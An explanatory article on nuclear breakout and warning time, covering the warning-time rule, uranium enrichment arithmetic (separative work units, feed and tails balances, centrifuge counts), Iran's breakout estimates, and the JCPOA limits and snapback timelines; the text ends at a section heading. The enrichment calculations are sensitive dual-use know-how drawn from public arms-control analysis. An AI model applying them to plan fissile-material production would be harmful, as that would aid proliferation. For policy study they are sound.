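# Breakout time and warning time in nonproliferation, and what AI does to them

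## What are breakout time and warning time?

Breakout time is the time a state would need, from the decision to start, to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in the explosion. Warning time is the time between other governments detecting the attempt and the state reaching its goal. Diplomats use both to judge whether an agreement against nuclear weapons would still protect anyone if a member cheated. The terms became widely known in arms control through the JCPOA, the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, but the idea is much older. An American plan of 1946 already called for "early, unambiguous and reliable signals" that a nation was preparing for atomic war, according to *IAEA Safeguards*, a booklet by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 1983) about its inspections.

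In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) describe a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others find it. They think the detection technologies are still ahead, but they worry that AI will help states hide programmes before it helps others find them, because commercial AI improves continuously while inspection agencies tend to upgrade only after a crisis.

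### Why the material is the step to watch

The "critical and indispensable ingredient" of a nuclear explosive is either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, according to the National Academies' *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1980s American study. Neither occurs in nature in usable form, so a state has to make, buy or steal it.

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the kind of atom that fuels an explosion. Enrichment raises that share, usually with gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Fuel for power plants is about 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, anything above 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade normally means at least 90 percent. The same equipment can produce all of these levels, as Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) explains,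 and only the way operators run it differs.

Plutonium forms in reactors when uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons. It stays in the used fuel along with intensely radioactive waste, and a reprocessing plant can separate it out chemically. Some countries also do this to make new fuel for civilian use, so a reprocessing plant, like a centrifuge hall, does not by itself prove that a country has a weapons programme.

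Inspectors judge how much material is enough for a bomb using the significant quantity, which is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for material lost in processing. It is a planning number, and experienced weapon states have built warheads with less.

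Weaponisation, the next step, turns the material into a usable weapon. It is much harder to detect because it can be done in small laboratories or at scattered sites, whereas enrichment and reprocessing either need large plants or give off traces that instruments can pick up. Allison and Herzog give this as the reason monitoring has long concentrated on the material. Another reason to focus on the material is that producing it is arguably the hardest and most resource-intensive step, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

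Nuclear material is also suited to accounting. According to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, inspectors can detect and measure most nuclear materials fairly easily, but not conventional explosives, poison gas or bacteria. In the early years, few countries had any nuclear material, which was a further advantage.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the only ones that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept IAEA inspections (Article III), but they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy (Article IV). A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have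 put its supreme interests at risk (Article X). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

Under Article IV, a member can lawfully own centrifuges and stocks of enriched uranium, so it can be quite close to a bomb without breaking any rule. The National Academies noted that international agreements had drawn the line at manufacturing the explosive, and that Japan and West Germany, both members in good standing, could have produced weapons at short notice. As the Arms Control Association points out, every country therefore has a breakout time, long or short. The number measures what a state could do and doesn't show what it intends. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls the wider question "nuclear latency" and describes it in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* as "both exceedingly important and poorly understood".

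The IAEA checks that members keep their promise. Its checks are called safeguards, which Madden (2026), an IAEA evaluator, defines in *Viewpoint* as technical measures to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful activities to weapons. Governments declare their material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors compare the records with what they find, and also look for undeclared material and activities. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states and checked more than 24,000 seals. It also kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

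The agency can gather and report evidence, but it has no power to enforce anything, so any response has to come from governments.

### Four intervals and one rule

Suppose a state decides to produce material for a bomb and starts breaking the rules the same day. Call that day month 0.

- Breakout time runs from month 0 until the state has enough fissile material for one weapon.
- Detection time runs from month 0, when the violation starts, until others have evidence of it.
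- Warning time runs from detection to the finish line.
- Response time also begins at detection. It is the time others need to confirm the evidence, decide and act with effect.

(The IAEA uses "detection time" differently in its own planning, for the time available to catch a violation before it is too late.)

An analyst has to state whether the endpoint is the material or the finished weapon. Designers usually choose the material, because a state that has it can move it somewhere unknown and finish the weapon in buildings that look like any others. This choice is cautious, since weaponisation would take further months, and some of that time might still be usable.

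The design rule follows directly:

time to the finish line > detection time + response time

Warning time must be longer than response time. Policy analysts call this requirement timely warning, though strictly that term also allows the two to be equal. Ploughshares' *Breakout*, written during the negotiations with Iran, similarly says that breakout has to take long enough for others to detect it and marshal a strong response.

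If a state needs 12 months to get the material and inspectors need 1 month to detect the violation, 11 months of warning remain. If governments then need 6 months to respond, there are 5 months of margin. A second case changes only the breakout time, from 12 months to 3, which is about what analysts estimated for Iran before an interim deal in 2013.

| | Rule holds | Rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 12 months | 3 months |
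| Detection time | 1 month | 1 month |
| Warning time | 11 months | 2 months |
| Response time | 6 months | 6 months |
| Margin | 5 months | 4 months too late |

In the failing case, the inspectors did nothing wrong and were as quick as before, but the state still had its material four months before anyone could stop it.

The words "with effect" in the definition of response time mean that it includes the time a response takes to work. If a government announces sanctions within a week but they need a year to change anything, its response time is about a year.

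### Ways to make the rule hold

A designer facing the failing case can lengthen the violator's path, detect sooner or respond faster, but these are not equally useful. Even detecting the violation on the first day would recover only one month of the four. When breakout time is shorter than response time, no amount of inspection can make the design work.

Lengthening breakout time from 3 months to more than 7 would work. The way to do this is to limit how many centrifuges a state runs and how much enriched uranium it keeps. These limits are politically difficult because the state has to give up something it may lawfully own, and it will want something in return.

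Governments could instead cut their own response time from 6 months to less than 2, partly by agreeing in advance on what counts as a violation and what will follow. The JCPOA had a mechanism of this kind, called snapback, which could restore UN sanctions on Iran without a vote that a permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

In practice negotiators combine these methods. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* describes the realistic aim of the Iran talks as making breakout harder and less attractive, since nobody could make it impossible. Limits on enrichment lengthened breakout time, and closer monitoring was meant to catch a secret effort quickly. Breakout time also gave the two sides a number to bargain over. A State Department official called it "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals, in an email quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear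 Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

### Why the rule also deters

If the rule holds and governments act on it, a violator faces sanctions or air strikes and still doesn't get a bomb. A state that expects this has less reason to start. The IAEA lists deterrence "through the risk of early detection" among the purposes of safeguards. It expects the effect to grow as its ability to detect violations improves, but admits that it cannot really quantify the effect.

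Allison and Herzog suggest that where detection is strong, a state that wants the option of a bomb tends to "hedge" by building up civilian technology within the law and putting off the decision. Where detection is weak, hiding a programme looks more promising. They add that the effect can also reverse, because one state's successful challenge may weaken the deterrent for all the others.

It is hard to establish how much safeguards deter states from building nuclear weapons. Only nine states have them, which could reflect deterrence or could mean that most governments never wanted them. The National Academies attributed the restraint of Japan and West Germany to their conviction that a bomb was against their interests and to the legal commitments they had made on that basis. An IAEA booklet on safeguards concedes that the deterrent matters "in very few cases, if any". A few cases may be enough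 to justify safeguards, given what is at stake in each.

### What the rule takes for granted

The arithmetic is simple mainly because it assumes few actors, known sites, a slow physical step, and someone able and willing to act.

Inspectors and intelligence services can focus most of their effort on a small number of governments because few actors are able to build a bomb. The nine nuclear-armed states held a total of 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026), and only a handful of other states have come close enough to worry anyone. The National Academies judged that almost no group working outside an organised nuclear programme could build a bomb.

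The assumption about known sites is weaker. The one-year estimate behind the JCPOA was based on Iran using its declared plants, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones, a route analysts call sneak-out. Iraq took this route before 1991, with an extensive programme that safeguards largely missed. Inspectors can also lose the ability to monitor known sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after American and Israeli air strikes in June 2025. A year later, it still could not draw a conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the agency's board that the British government published.

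Agreements help keep breakout slow. A state that has already enriched a large stock of uranium most of the way has little left to do, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran would have needed "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. New technology could also reduce the time available to respond. The National Academies were already concerned that laser enrichment might allow smaller and less distinctive plants, and Allison and Herzog now think AI and 3D printing could shrink the footprint of a weapons programme.

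The remaining requirement is willingness to act, which inspectors cannot provide. Response time depends on whether governments believe the evidence, whether they agree with one another and what they are prepared to risk, so it is not fixed at the six months used in the example above. No breakout time is long enough if a government decides to do nothing.

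## How is breakout time calculated?

The example above took breakout times of 12 months and 3 months as given. To calculate one for a state with centrifuges, analysts divide the enrichment work that one bomb's worth of uranium needs by the work the state's machines can do in a year:

breakout time = work needed ÷ work the centrifuges do per year

Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, does about 1 SWU a year. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), points out that Iran has no plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, so estimates for Iran cover only uranium.

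### Feed, product and tails

Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, treat the centrifuge as a black box. One stream of uranium, the feed, goes in, and two streams come out. The product has a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the tails, or waste, have a lower share.

The process neither creates nor destroys uranium, so the total mass has to balance, and so does the mass of uranium-235:

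F = P + T

F × x_F = P × x_P + T × x_T

F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in that stream. Combining the two equations gives the amount of feed a state needs for a given amount of product:

F = P × (x_P − x_T) ÷ (x_F − x_T)

The operators choose how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving less lets them extract more from each kilogram of feed but takes more enrichment work. Holdren gives 0.2 to 0.4 percent as the usual range, depending on whether uranium or enrichment work is more expensive. A state in a hurry would leave more to reduce the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* gives the example of Iran feeding in 3.5 percent uranium and leaving 1 percent in the tails, which would make the tails richer in uranium-235 than natural uranium.

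### Measuring the work

It would be simpler to measure a centrifuge by how much it raises the enrichment level, but that depends on the gas inside it. The same machine running in the same way achieves different increases with different feeds, and none at all with a pure isotope. According to Barzashka and Oelrich, the physicist Paul Dirac first treated this problem in 1941. He gave each batch of uranium a "value", equal to its mass multiplied by a function of its enrichment. The function makes a machine's output come out the same whatever the concentration of the feed:

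V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Some texts, such as the online tutorial *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)*, reverse the sign of both factors, which gives the same numbers. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. It is 1.76 for uranium enriched to 90 percent and 5.77 for tails at 0.3 percent. Tails have a high value, despite having little use, because they are almost pure uranium-238.

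Separative work is the value that comes out minus the value that went in:

SWU = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

### Three starting points for one bomb's worth

One significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) comes to 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. Suppose a state wants that amount and has 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, the number the JCPOA allowed Iran to operate, each doing 1 SWU a year.

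If the state starts with natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails, the balance equation gives about 6,060 kg of feed and 6,035 kg of tails. The work is the value of the product plus that of the tails minus that of the feed, which is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,360 SWU. Barzashka and Oelrich give the same figure. The centrifuges would need almost 13 months.

Now suppose the state already has plenty of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, the highest level the JCPOA permitted, and leaves tails at 1.5 percent. It needs about 1,130 kg of this feed, but only about 1,100 SWU.

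Producing 27.8 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from 60 percent enriched feed, with tails at 20 percent, requires 48.6 kg of feed and leaves 20.8 kg of tails. The separative work is the value of the product (48.8) plus the value of the tails (17.3) minus the value of the feed (3.9), or about 62 separative work units (SWU).

| Feed | Tails | Feed needed | Work | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
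| Natural uranium | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 12.7 months |
| 3.67% | 1.5% | 1,130 kg | 1,100 SWU | 2.6 months |
| 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 4.5 days |

In the 60 percent case, a single cascade would be enough, rather than a large plant. A cascade is a group of centrifuges connected so that each passes its gas on to others, and one might hold 174 advanced machines. At 6 SWU a year each, they would do 1,044 SWU a year and finish in about three weeks. The same cascade would need more than five years if it started from natural uranium.

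### Why the stockpile can matter more than the machines

Most of the enrichment work comes early. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. If none of those 7 are lost, the centrifuges have to remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, another 179 to reach 60 percent, and then only 4 more to reach 90 percent.

A country with an enriched stockpile has therefore already done much of the work of reaching weapons grade. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 percent, the level of ordinary power-plant fuel, takes 71 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent. By his figures, producing about 440 kg of 60 percent uranium took some 55,000 separative work units (SWU), and raising all of it to 93 percent would take only about 1,500 more.

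The three cases above differ in their tails as well as their feed, which slightly exaggerates the effect of the feed. The effect is still large with the same tails. A spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, does this calculation. With tails at 0.4 percent throughout, a kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from 3.67 percent feed and 18 from 19.75 percent feed.

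In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, showed how breakout time depends on the number of centrifuges and the material fed into them. Iran then had about 9,000 IR-1 centrifuges running and another 9,000 idle. He estimated that breakout would take six to seven months with the running machines and natural uranium. Iran could have cut this to about three months either by switching on the idle machines or by feeding the running ones with its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent.

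The difference is far greater at 60 percent enrichment. A state starting from natural uranium would need more than 400,000 IR-1s to make a bomb's worth as quickly as 5,060 could from 60 percent feed. A cap on centrifuges therefore does little if an agreement lets the state keep a large, highly enriched stock.

Leaving more uranium-235 in the tails helps only a state with feed to spare. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant just large enough to fuel one big power reactor and calculate how many bombs' worth of uranium it could make in a year instead. It could make 20 from natural uranium, 52 from reactor fuel, and 85 from reactor fuel if the operators also let the tails rise from 0.3 to 1.2 percent uranium-235. With the higher tails, the operators discard 30 percent of the uranium-235 in the reactor fuel, up from 7.5 percent.

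### Ten bombs or nine?

The same arithmetic explains why people count Iran's stockpile differently. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its air strikes. The Associated Press (2025) reported that that amount could be enough for up to 10 bombs.

That number comes from dividing the uranium-235 in the stock by the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg per bomb. Sixty percent of 440.9 kg is 264.5 kg of uranium-235, which gives 10.6. But if Iran first enriched the material to 90 percent and left 20 percent in the tails, each bomb's worth would use 48.6 kg of the stock, and 440.9 kg would be enough for 9.1. The number is lower because about 4.2 kg of uranium-235 would be left in the tails for each bomb's worth. With tails at 5 percent, Iran would get 10.3 bombs'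 worth but would have to do somewhat more enrichment work.

The significant quantity is a planning figure, so neither number is a count of weapons. The US Department of Energy's equivalent figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). For a given feed and plant, the calculated breakout time is proportional to the amount of material the analyst assumes is needed.

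The enrichment level is also uncertain, because "up to 60 percent" is a ceiling. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) therefore assumes 54 percent. With only 1 percent uranium-235 left in the tails, this gives about 4.8 SWU per kilogram of 90 percent uranium, roughly double the 2.2 in the case above. At Iran's capacity in early 2025, the extra work would have added only days.

### What real estimates add

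The formula describes a plant that works perfectly and is ready on the first day. Real plants differ in several ways, some of which lengthen breakout time and some of which shorten it.

Breakout time depends partly on how the cascades are arranged. Engineers design a cascade for a particular feed and product, so a plant built to make reactor fuel can't just keep enriching to 90 percent. The usual route has four steps: from natural uranium to 3.5 percent, then to 20, to 60 and finally to weapons-grade. According to David Albright and Sarah Burkhard of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, A.Q. Khan's team developed this process for Pakistan, and it later spread to Iran. A state with enough low-enriched uranium can skip the first step, which saves a lot of time. Converting a plant also takes time, during which it may produce nothing.

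Centrifuges also break, especially when operators change how they run them, and some material is lost. The Arms Control Association lists breakage, wastage, the time needed to rearrange cascades and the rate of installing new centrifuges among the reasons estimates differ. In June 2020, published estimates for Iran ranged from three to six months, although the analysts all used the same IAEA report.

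Installing new centrifuges shortens breakout time. *Coming Up Short*, a Substack post from 2026, includes them in a simple month-by-month model of the JCPOA. Iran starts with 5,000 SWU a year of capacity and 300 kg of 3.67 percent uranium, and adds two cascades of about 170 IR-1s every month. By the end of the seventh month it has the 1,000 kg of feed it needs for 25 kg of product. Enriching this to 90 percent takes almost two more months, for a total of nine. The post attributes the rest of the official one-year figure to the time needed to rearrange cascades, "with some hand-waving". It uses the same model, with faster installation and better machines, to compare possible new deals.

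The post also contains two errors that are easy to make. It gives the tails in the first stage as 0.003 percent, but the correct figure is 0.3 percent, or 0.003 as a fraction. The post's other figures, 8.5 kg of natural uranium and 4.7 SWU per kilogram of 3.67 percent product, fit only 0.3 percent. It also treats the 300 kg as uranium, although the JCPOA's limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Uranium makes up about two-thirds of that gas by weight, so Iran would have started with 203 kg of uranium. In this model the correction adds less than a month, but mixing up the two weights for a whole bomb's worth of feed would give an answer that is wrong by half.

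Breakout time also depends on the output of each centrifuge. Heinonen put the average for Iran's IR-1s at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At 0.75, the natural-uranium case above takes 17 months instead of 12.7. The IR-1 is the best-documented Iranian centrifuge. By 2020, IAEA reports had covered it for more than a decade, and the Arms Control Association cites a newspaper report that the United States had a cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions.

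Outsiders know much less about the newer IR-6. Albright's group infers from Iran's production that each centrifuge provides about 5 SWU a year, Lincy and Milhollin assume 6.6, and Iran has claimed about 10. At those rates, the single cascade in the 60 percent case would need 26, 20 and 13 days respectively.

### How the Institute builds its estimates

The Institute for Science and International Security published breakout estimates for Iran for more than 15 years. Its current method comes from *New Estimates of Iran's Breakout Capabilities at Declared Sites* (Albright and Burkhard, 2019), which introduced a calculator for "realistic, minimum breakout times". The calculator starts from the ideal calculation above and then lengthens the result, using corrections from computer simulations of Iranian cascades that the Institute had run with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia.

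*Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020) explains the other choices. Albright and Burkhard take the uranium stocks and the number of installed centrifuges from the IAEA's quarterly reports. They ignore uranium enriched to less than 2 percent, because using it would mean modifying the cascades for little gain, and they usually add about two weeks for setup. They also assume that Iran would reinstall stored centrifuges at a rate of two IR-1 cascades a month. Their target is 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in total, a tenth less than the 27.8 kg that contains 25 kg of uranium-235.

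The corrections can be large. Shortly before the JCPOA took effect, Iran had over 18,000 IR-1 centrifuges and far more 3.5 percent enriched uranium than it needed for one bomb. Simple division, with tails at 1.5 percent, gives a breakout time of about three weeks. The Institute's calculator gives 2.2 months, including two weeks of set-up.

A single assumption can change the result just as much. For January 2016, when the JCPOA's limits came into force, the calculator gives 12.4 months if Iran reinstalls only IR-1s, as the US Department of Energy assumed. If Iran also reinstalls the 1,000 more advanced IR-2m machines it had in storage, the calculator gives seven to eight months. The Institute considers the second scenario more likely, since the IR-2ms were among Iran's best machines and broke down less often. This is plausible, because Iran put a cascade of IR-2ms back into use soon after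 it began to breach the deal in 2019.

The estimate for February 2020 depended on how enriched Iran's uranium was. Iran had 1,113 kg of usable low-enriched uranium, weighed as gas. If this was enriched to 4.5 percent, Iran needed only 900 kg for one bomb and could use the three-step route throughout, which would take 3.1 months. If the average was 3.5 percent, it needed 1,250 kg and would have had to make up the shortfall by enriching natural uranium in four steps, which would take 4.6 months including set-up time. Albright and Burkhard didn't know which was right, so they reported 3.8 months, roughly the midpoint.

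The later figures in the table come from two reports titled *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, one from the Institute for Science and International Security (2021) and one by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025).

| Date | Institute's estimate | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | 1.0–1.6 months | Before the interim deal |
| Mid-2014 | 1.9–2.2 months | Interim deal in force |
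| January 2016 | 12.4 months, or 7–8 with IR-2ms | JCPOA limits in force |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months (3.1–4.6) | Iran exceeding the limits |
| September 2021 | As short as 1 month | First 10 kg of 60% uranium |
| February 2025 | Less than 1 week | 275 kg of 60% uranium |

For the 2025 estimate, Albright and colleagues assumed that Iran would use all ten IR-6 cascades at Fordow, its underground enrichment plant, and leave tails enriched to 5 percent. They concluded that Iran could turn its whole 60 percent stock into 174 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a little over three weeks. The plain formula gives almost exactly the same answer without a correction for inefficiency. This is partly because they derived their figure of 5 SWU per machine by matching an ideal calculation to Fordow's actual output, so it already includes much of the plant's losses. Starting from 60 percent also leaves less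 room for error than taking four steps from natural uranium.

They add that by a strict definition Iran's breakout time was already zero, since it held several significant quantities of highly enriched uranium. The estimate of less than a week was for producing weapons-grade material.

Albright and Burkhard describe these figures as credible worst cases, not averages. Iran's programme was secretive and changing quickly, and in their view nobody could assign probabilities to everything that might delay it. A minimum is sensible for checking whether a warning rule holds, because the rule has to work even if the violator has few problems, but it is a poor prediction of how long Iran would have taken. The figures also aren't absolute minimums, since Iran could have had machines that nobody had counted.

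The Institute for Science and International Security stopped estimating Iran's breakout time after the air strikes of June 2025. Its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, almost 22,000, and that any estimate would require "unsubstantiated speculation" about surviving machines and accessible uranium. The Institute's 2026 analysis of the same title says that the IAEA still could not report the state of the centrifuges in June 2026.

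Analysts can still calculate breakout time from assumptions. Holdren supposes that Iran could use 1 percent of its former centrifuges and a quarter of its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. At the low end of his range, those centrifuges would provide 1,000 SWU a year, enough to make about 70 kg of 93 percent enriched uranium in four and a half months. The first 27.8 kg would take less than two months.

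## How did the 2015 Iran deal turn a one-year target into limits?

American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at about two to three months when talks on a lasting agreement began, after the interim deal of November 2013. According to Defense One, the US negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. They worked backwards from that target to the limits in the JCPOA, which Iran and the six powers concluded in July 2015.

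Officials did not always agree on the starting point. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz told senators in July 2015 that breakout time was then two to three months. Secretary of State John Kerry said that month that the interim deal had already raised it from two months to "maybe six months or so", according to The Iran Primer's *Kerry Explains the Deal at CFR*. They may have made different assumptions. The estimate of two to three months assumes Iran would use every installed centrifuge and its stock of enriched uranium, whereas Heinonen's six to seven months left out the idle machines and the stock.

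### Why a year?

Colin Kahl (2013), a former Pentagon official, told Congress that diplomacy should stop Iran from reaching the point where it could make bomb material too quickly or secretly for others to detect it and respond in time. This was the timely-warning rule, but it didn't specify how much time was enough. That was still unsettled in May 2014, when Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said that proposed breakout times ranged from six months to two years and that the choice would come down to "a political judgment", as IPS News reported.

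*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year figure to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, until recently President Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October 2014 Kerry was calling a year the minimum, and early in 2015 the British foreign secretary called it the six powers' "key red line".

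Kerry gave the fullest explanation of the one-year target after the deal was done. He said a year would leave time to respond with more sanctions, then ultimatums and finally, if necessary, force. He added that two months was "more than we need, but we want the cushion". Obama told NPR that if Iran threw out the inspectors and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond".

None of this shows that the 12-month target came from measuring how long a response would take. According to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), a reporter asked a senior American official in March 2015 why the target was a year and not nine or 15 months. The official could not immediately recall, because the decision was so old, and then described a classified model that the national laboratories had checked. Negotiators can use a model like that to check whether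 a set of limits produces a year, but not whether a year is enough.

Critics thought a year was too short for any response except an attack. Chin and Lincy argued that new sanctions would not take hold in that time, and quoted the physicist Robert Goldston, who called it "illusory" to expect sanctions to change a decision to build a bomb. A senator said in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 113-677* that after a one-year alarm the only option left would probably be military. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, wrote with Heinonen and Ray Takeyh in *The Iran Time Bomb*, an op-ed republished by Derasat, that Washington would first need time to validate the evidence.

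Samore's reason best withstands these objections, because bombing a known plant takes far less than a year. Governments could try sanctions and ultimatums first, but the case for a year did not depend on those measures succeeding.

### Trading centrifuges against uranium

Many combinations of limits give the same breakout time. One American official compared the talks to a Rubik's Cube and called the result "a package, not a checklist", in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on P5+1 Talks*. Another said any concession had to be "offset someplace else", in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015). Each of the six powers ran the proposals through its own model without showing the model to the others, and that official said their breakout times were "remarkably similar".

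The main limits on uranium appear below, with figures from *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center.

| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,500 | 6,104 IR-1s, of which 5,060 may enrich | 10 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | Nearly 12 tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Highest enrichment level | Nearly 20% until the interim deal | 3.67% | 15 years |
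| Enrichment at Fordow | About 700 machines enriching | None | 15 years |

The formulas from the previous section show how these limits trade off. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes 5,360 SWU, starting from natural uranium. The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains 203 kg of uranium. Enriching that much to 3.67 percent takes about 945 SWU, so Iran would need about 4,410 more if it started with this stockpile. The table is based on each IR-1 centrifuge doing 1 SWU a year with nothing going wrong.

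| Limits | Work remaining | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges, 300 kg at 3.67% | 4,410 SWU | 10.5 months |
| The same, with no stock | 5,360 SWU | 12.7 months |
| The same, with 600 kg | 3,470 SWU | 8.2 months |
| 10,120 centrifuges, 300 kg | 4,410 SWU | 5.2 months |
| 10,120 centrifuges, no stock | 5,360 SWU | 6.4 months |
| 5,060 centrifuges, 300 kg at 19.75% | 220 SWU | 16 days |

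The negotiators could have let Iran keep 600 kg and still held breakout time at 10.5 months by removing about 1,100 more centrifuges. They could not have offset twice as many centrifuges by cutting the stock, because even with no stock Iran would have been only six months from a bomb's worth of uranium. The enrichment ceiling mattered most. The same 300 kg enriched to just under 20 percent would contain more than enough uranium-235 for one bomb, and Iran could finish enriching it in about two weeks. That estimate lets the tails rise to about 9 percent, since Iran would have feed to spare. Officials spoke of a year rather than the ideal figure of 10.5 months partly because set-up and breakages would add time.

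A cap on the number of centrifuges would mean little if Iran could replace them with better ones, so the deal allowed only IR-1s to produce enriched uranium for the first ten years. Iran had to remove its 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more advanced model, and store them with the surplus IR-1s under IAEA monitoring. It could build new IR-1s only if the reserve of spares fell below 500. It could keep testing advanced models on a small scale, as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium.

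The ban on enrichment at Fordow was meant to make a military response more credible, since the design rule depended on the response as well as on breakout time. Fordow lies inside a mountain, where an air strike is least likely to succeed. About 1,000 IR-1s stayed there, a third of them for making medical and industrial isotopes and the rest on standby, but adding them to the 5,060 would have shortened breakout time by less than two months.

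The deal had to address plutonium separately. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one to two bombs a year, as Kerry (2015) told a Senate committee. The breakout estimate did not include the reactor because it was unfinished. Iran agreed to redesign it to make only small quantities of plutonium, poorly suited to weapons, and to send the used fuel abroad.

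### How much of the year the procedures used

The JCPOA also set deadlines for handling a suspected violation. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site and Iran objected, the two had 14 days from the request to settle it. The Joint Commission, made up of the deal's eight participants including Iran and the EU, then had seven days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes were enough, so the United States and the Europeans could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24. The 24 days began only with the formal request for access. Inspectors first had to ask Iran for an explanation, and the JCPOA set no deadline for that stage.

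Restoring sanctions took longer. A government with a complaint first went to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could take another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board could give its opinion in the same period. The Commission then had five days to consider that opinion. If the complaint was unresolved after these 35 days, the government could notify the Security Council, which started a further 30-day period.

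Under *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the UN Security Council would then vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them, whereas a veto normally blocks sanctions. If the Council adopted no resolution, the old sanctions would apply again at midnight after the thirtieth day. This procedure, called snapback, would take about 65 days from first complaint to restored sanctions.

If Iran had begun enriching to weapons grade at Natanz, its main declared plant, and inspectors had noticed on the first day, there would have been no dispute over access. Sanctions would have returned on day 65, leaving 300 days of the year. If governments had needed to go through a full dispute over access before complaining, sanctions would have returned on day 89, leaving 276 days, or about nine months. A dispute like that is more likely at a secret site, where the one-year estimate does not strictly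 apply.

The same procedures would have been useless with the 2013 breakout time of two to three months, or about 61 to 91 days. The 89-day sequence would have ended somewhere between two days before Iran had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb and four weeks after. Snapback alone takes longer than two months, so Kerry's remark that two months was more than enough can only have been true of military force.

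Restored sanctions would also take time to do economic damage, which would use up part of the nine or ten months left under the deal. The resolution exempted contracts signed before snapback, provided they complied with the deal. It also recorded Iran's statement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop observing its commitments. A government that used snapback would probably lose the limits on centrifuges and uranium at the same time, so snapback was a poor response to small violations. It was better suited to a rush to build a bomb, when Iran would already have abandoned the limits.

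### Did the limits really give a year?

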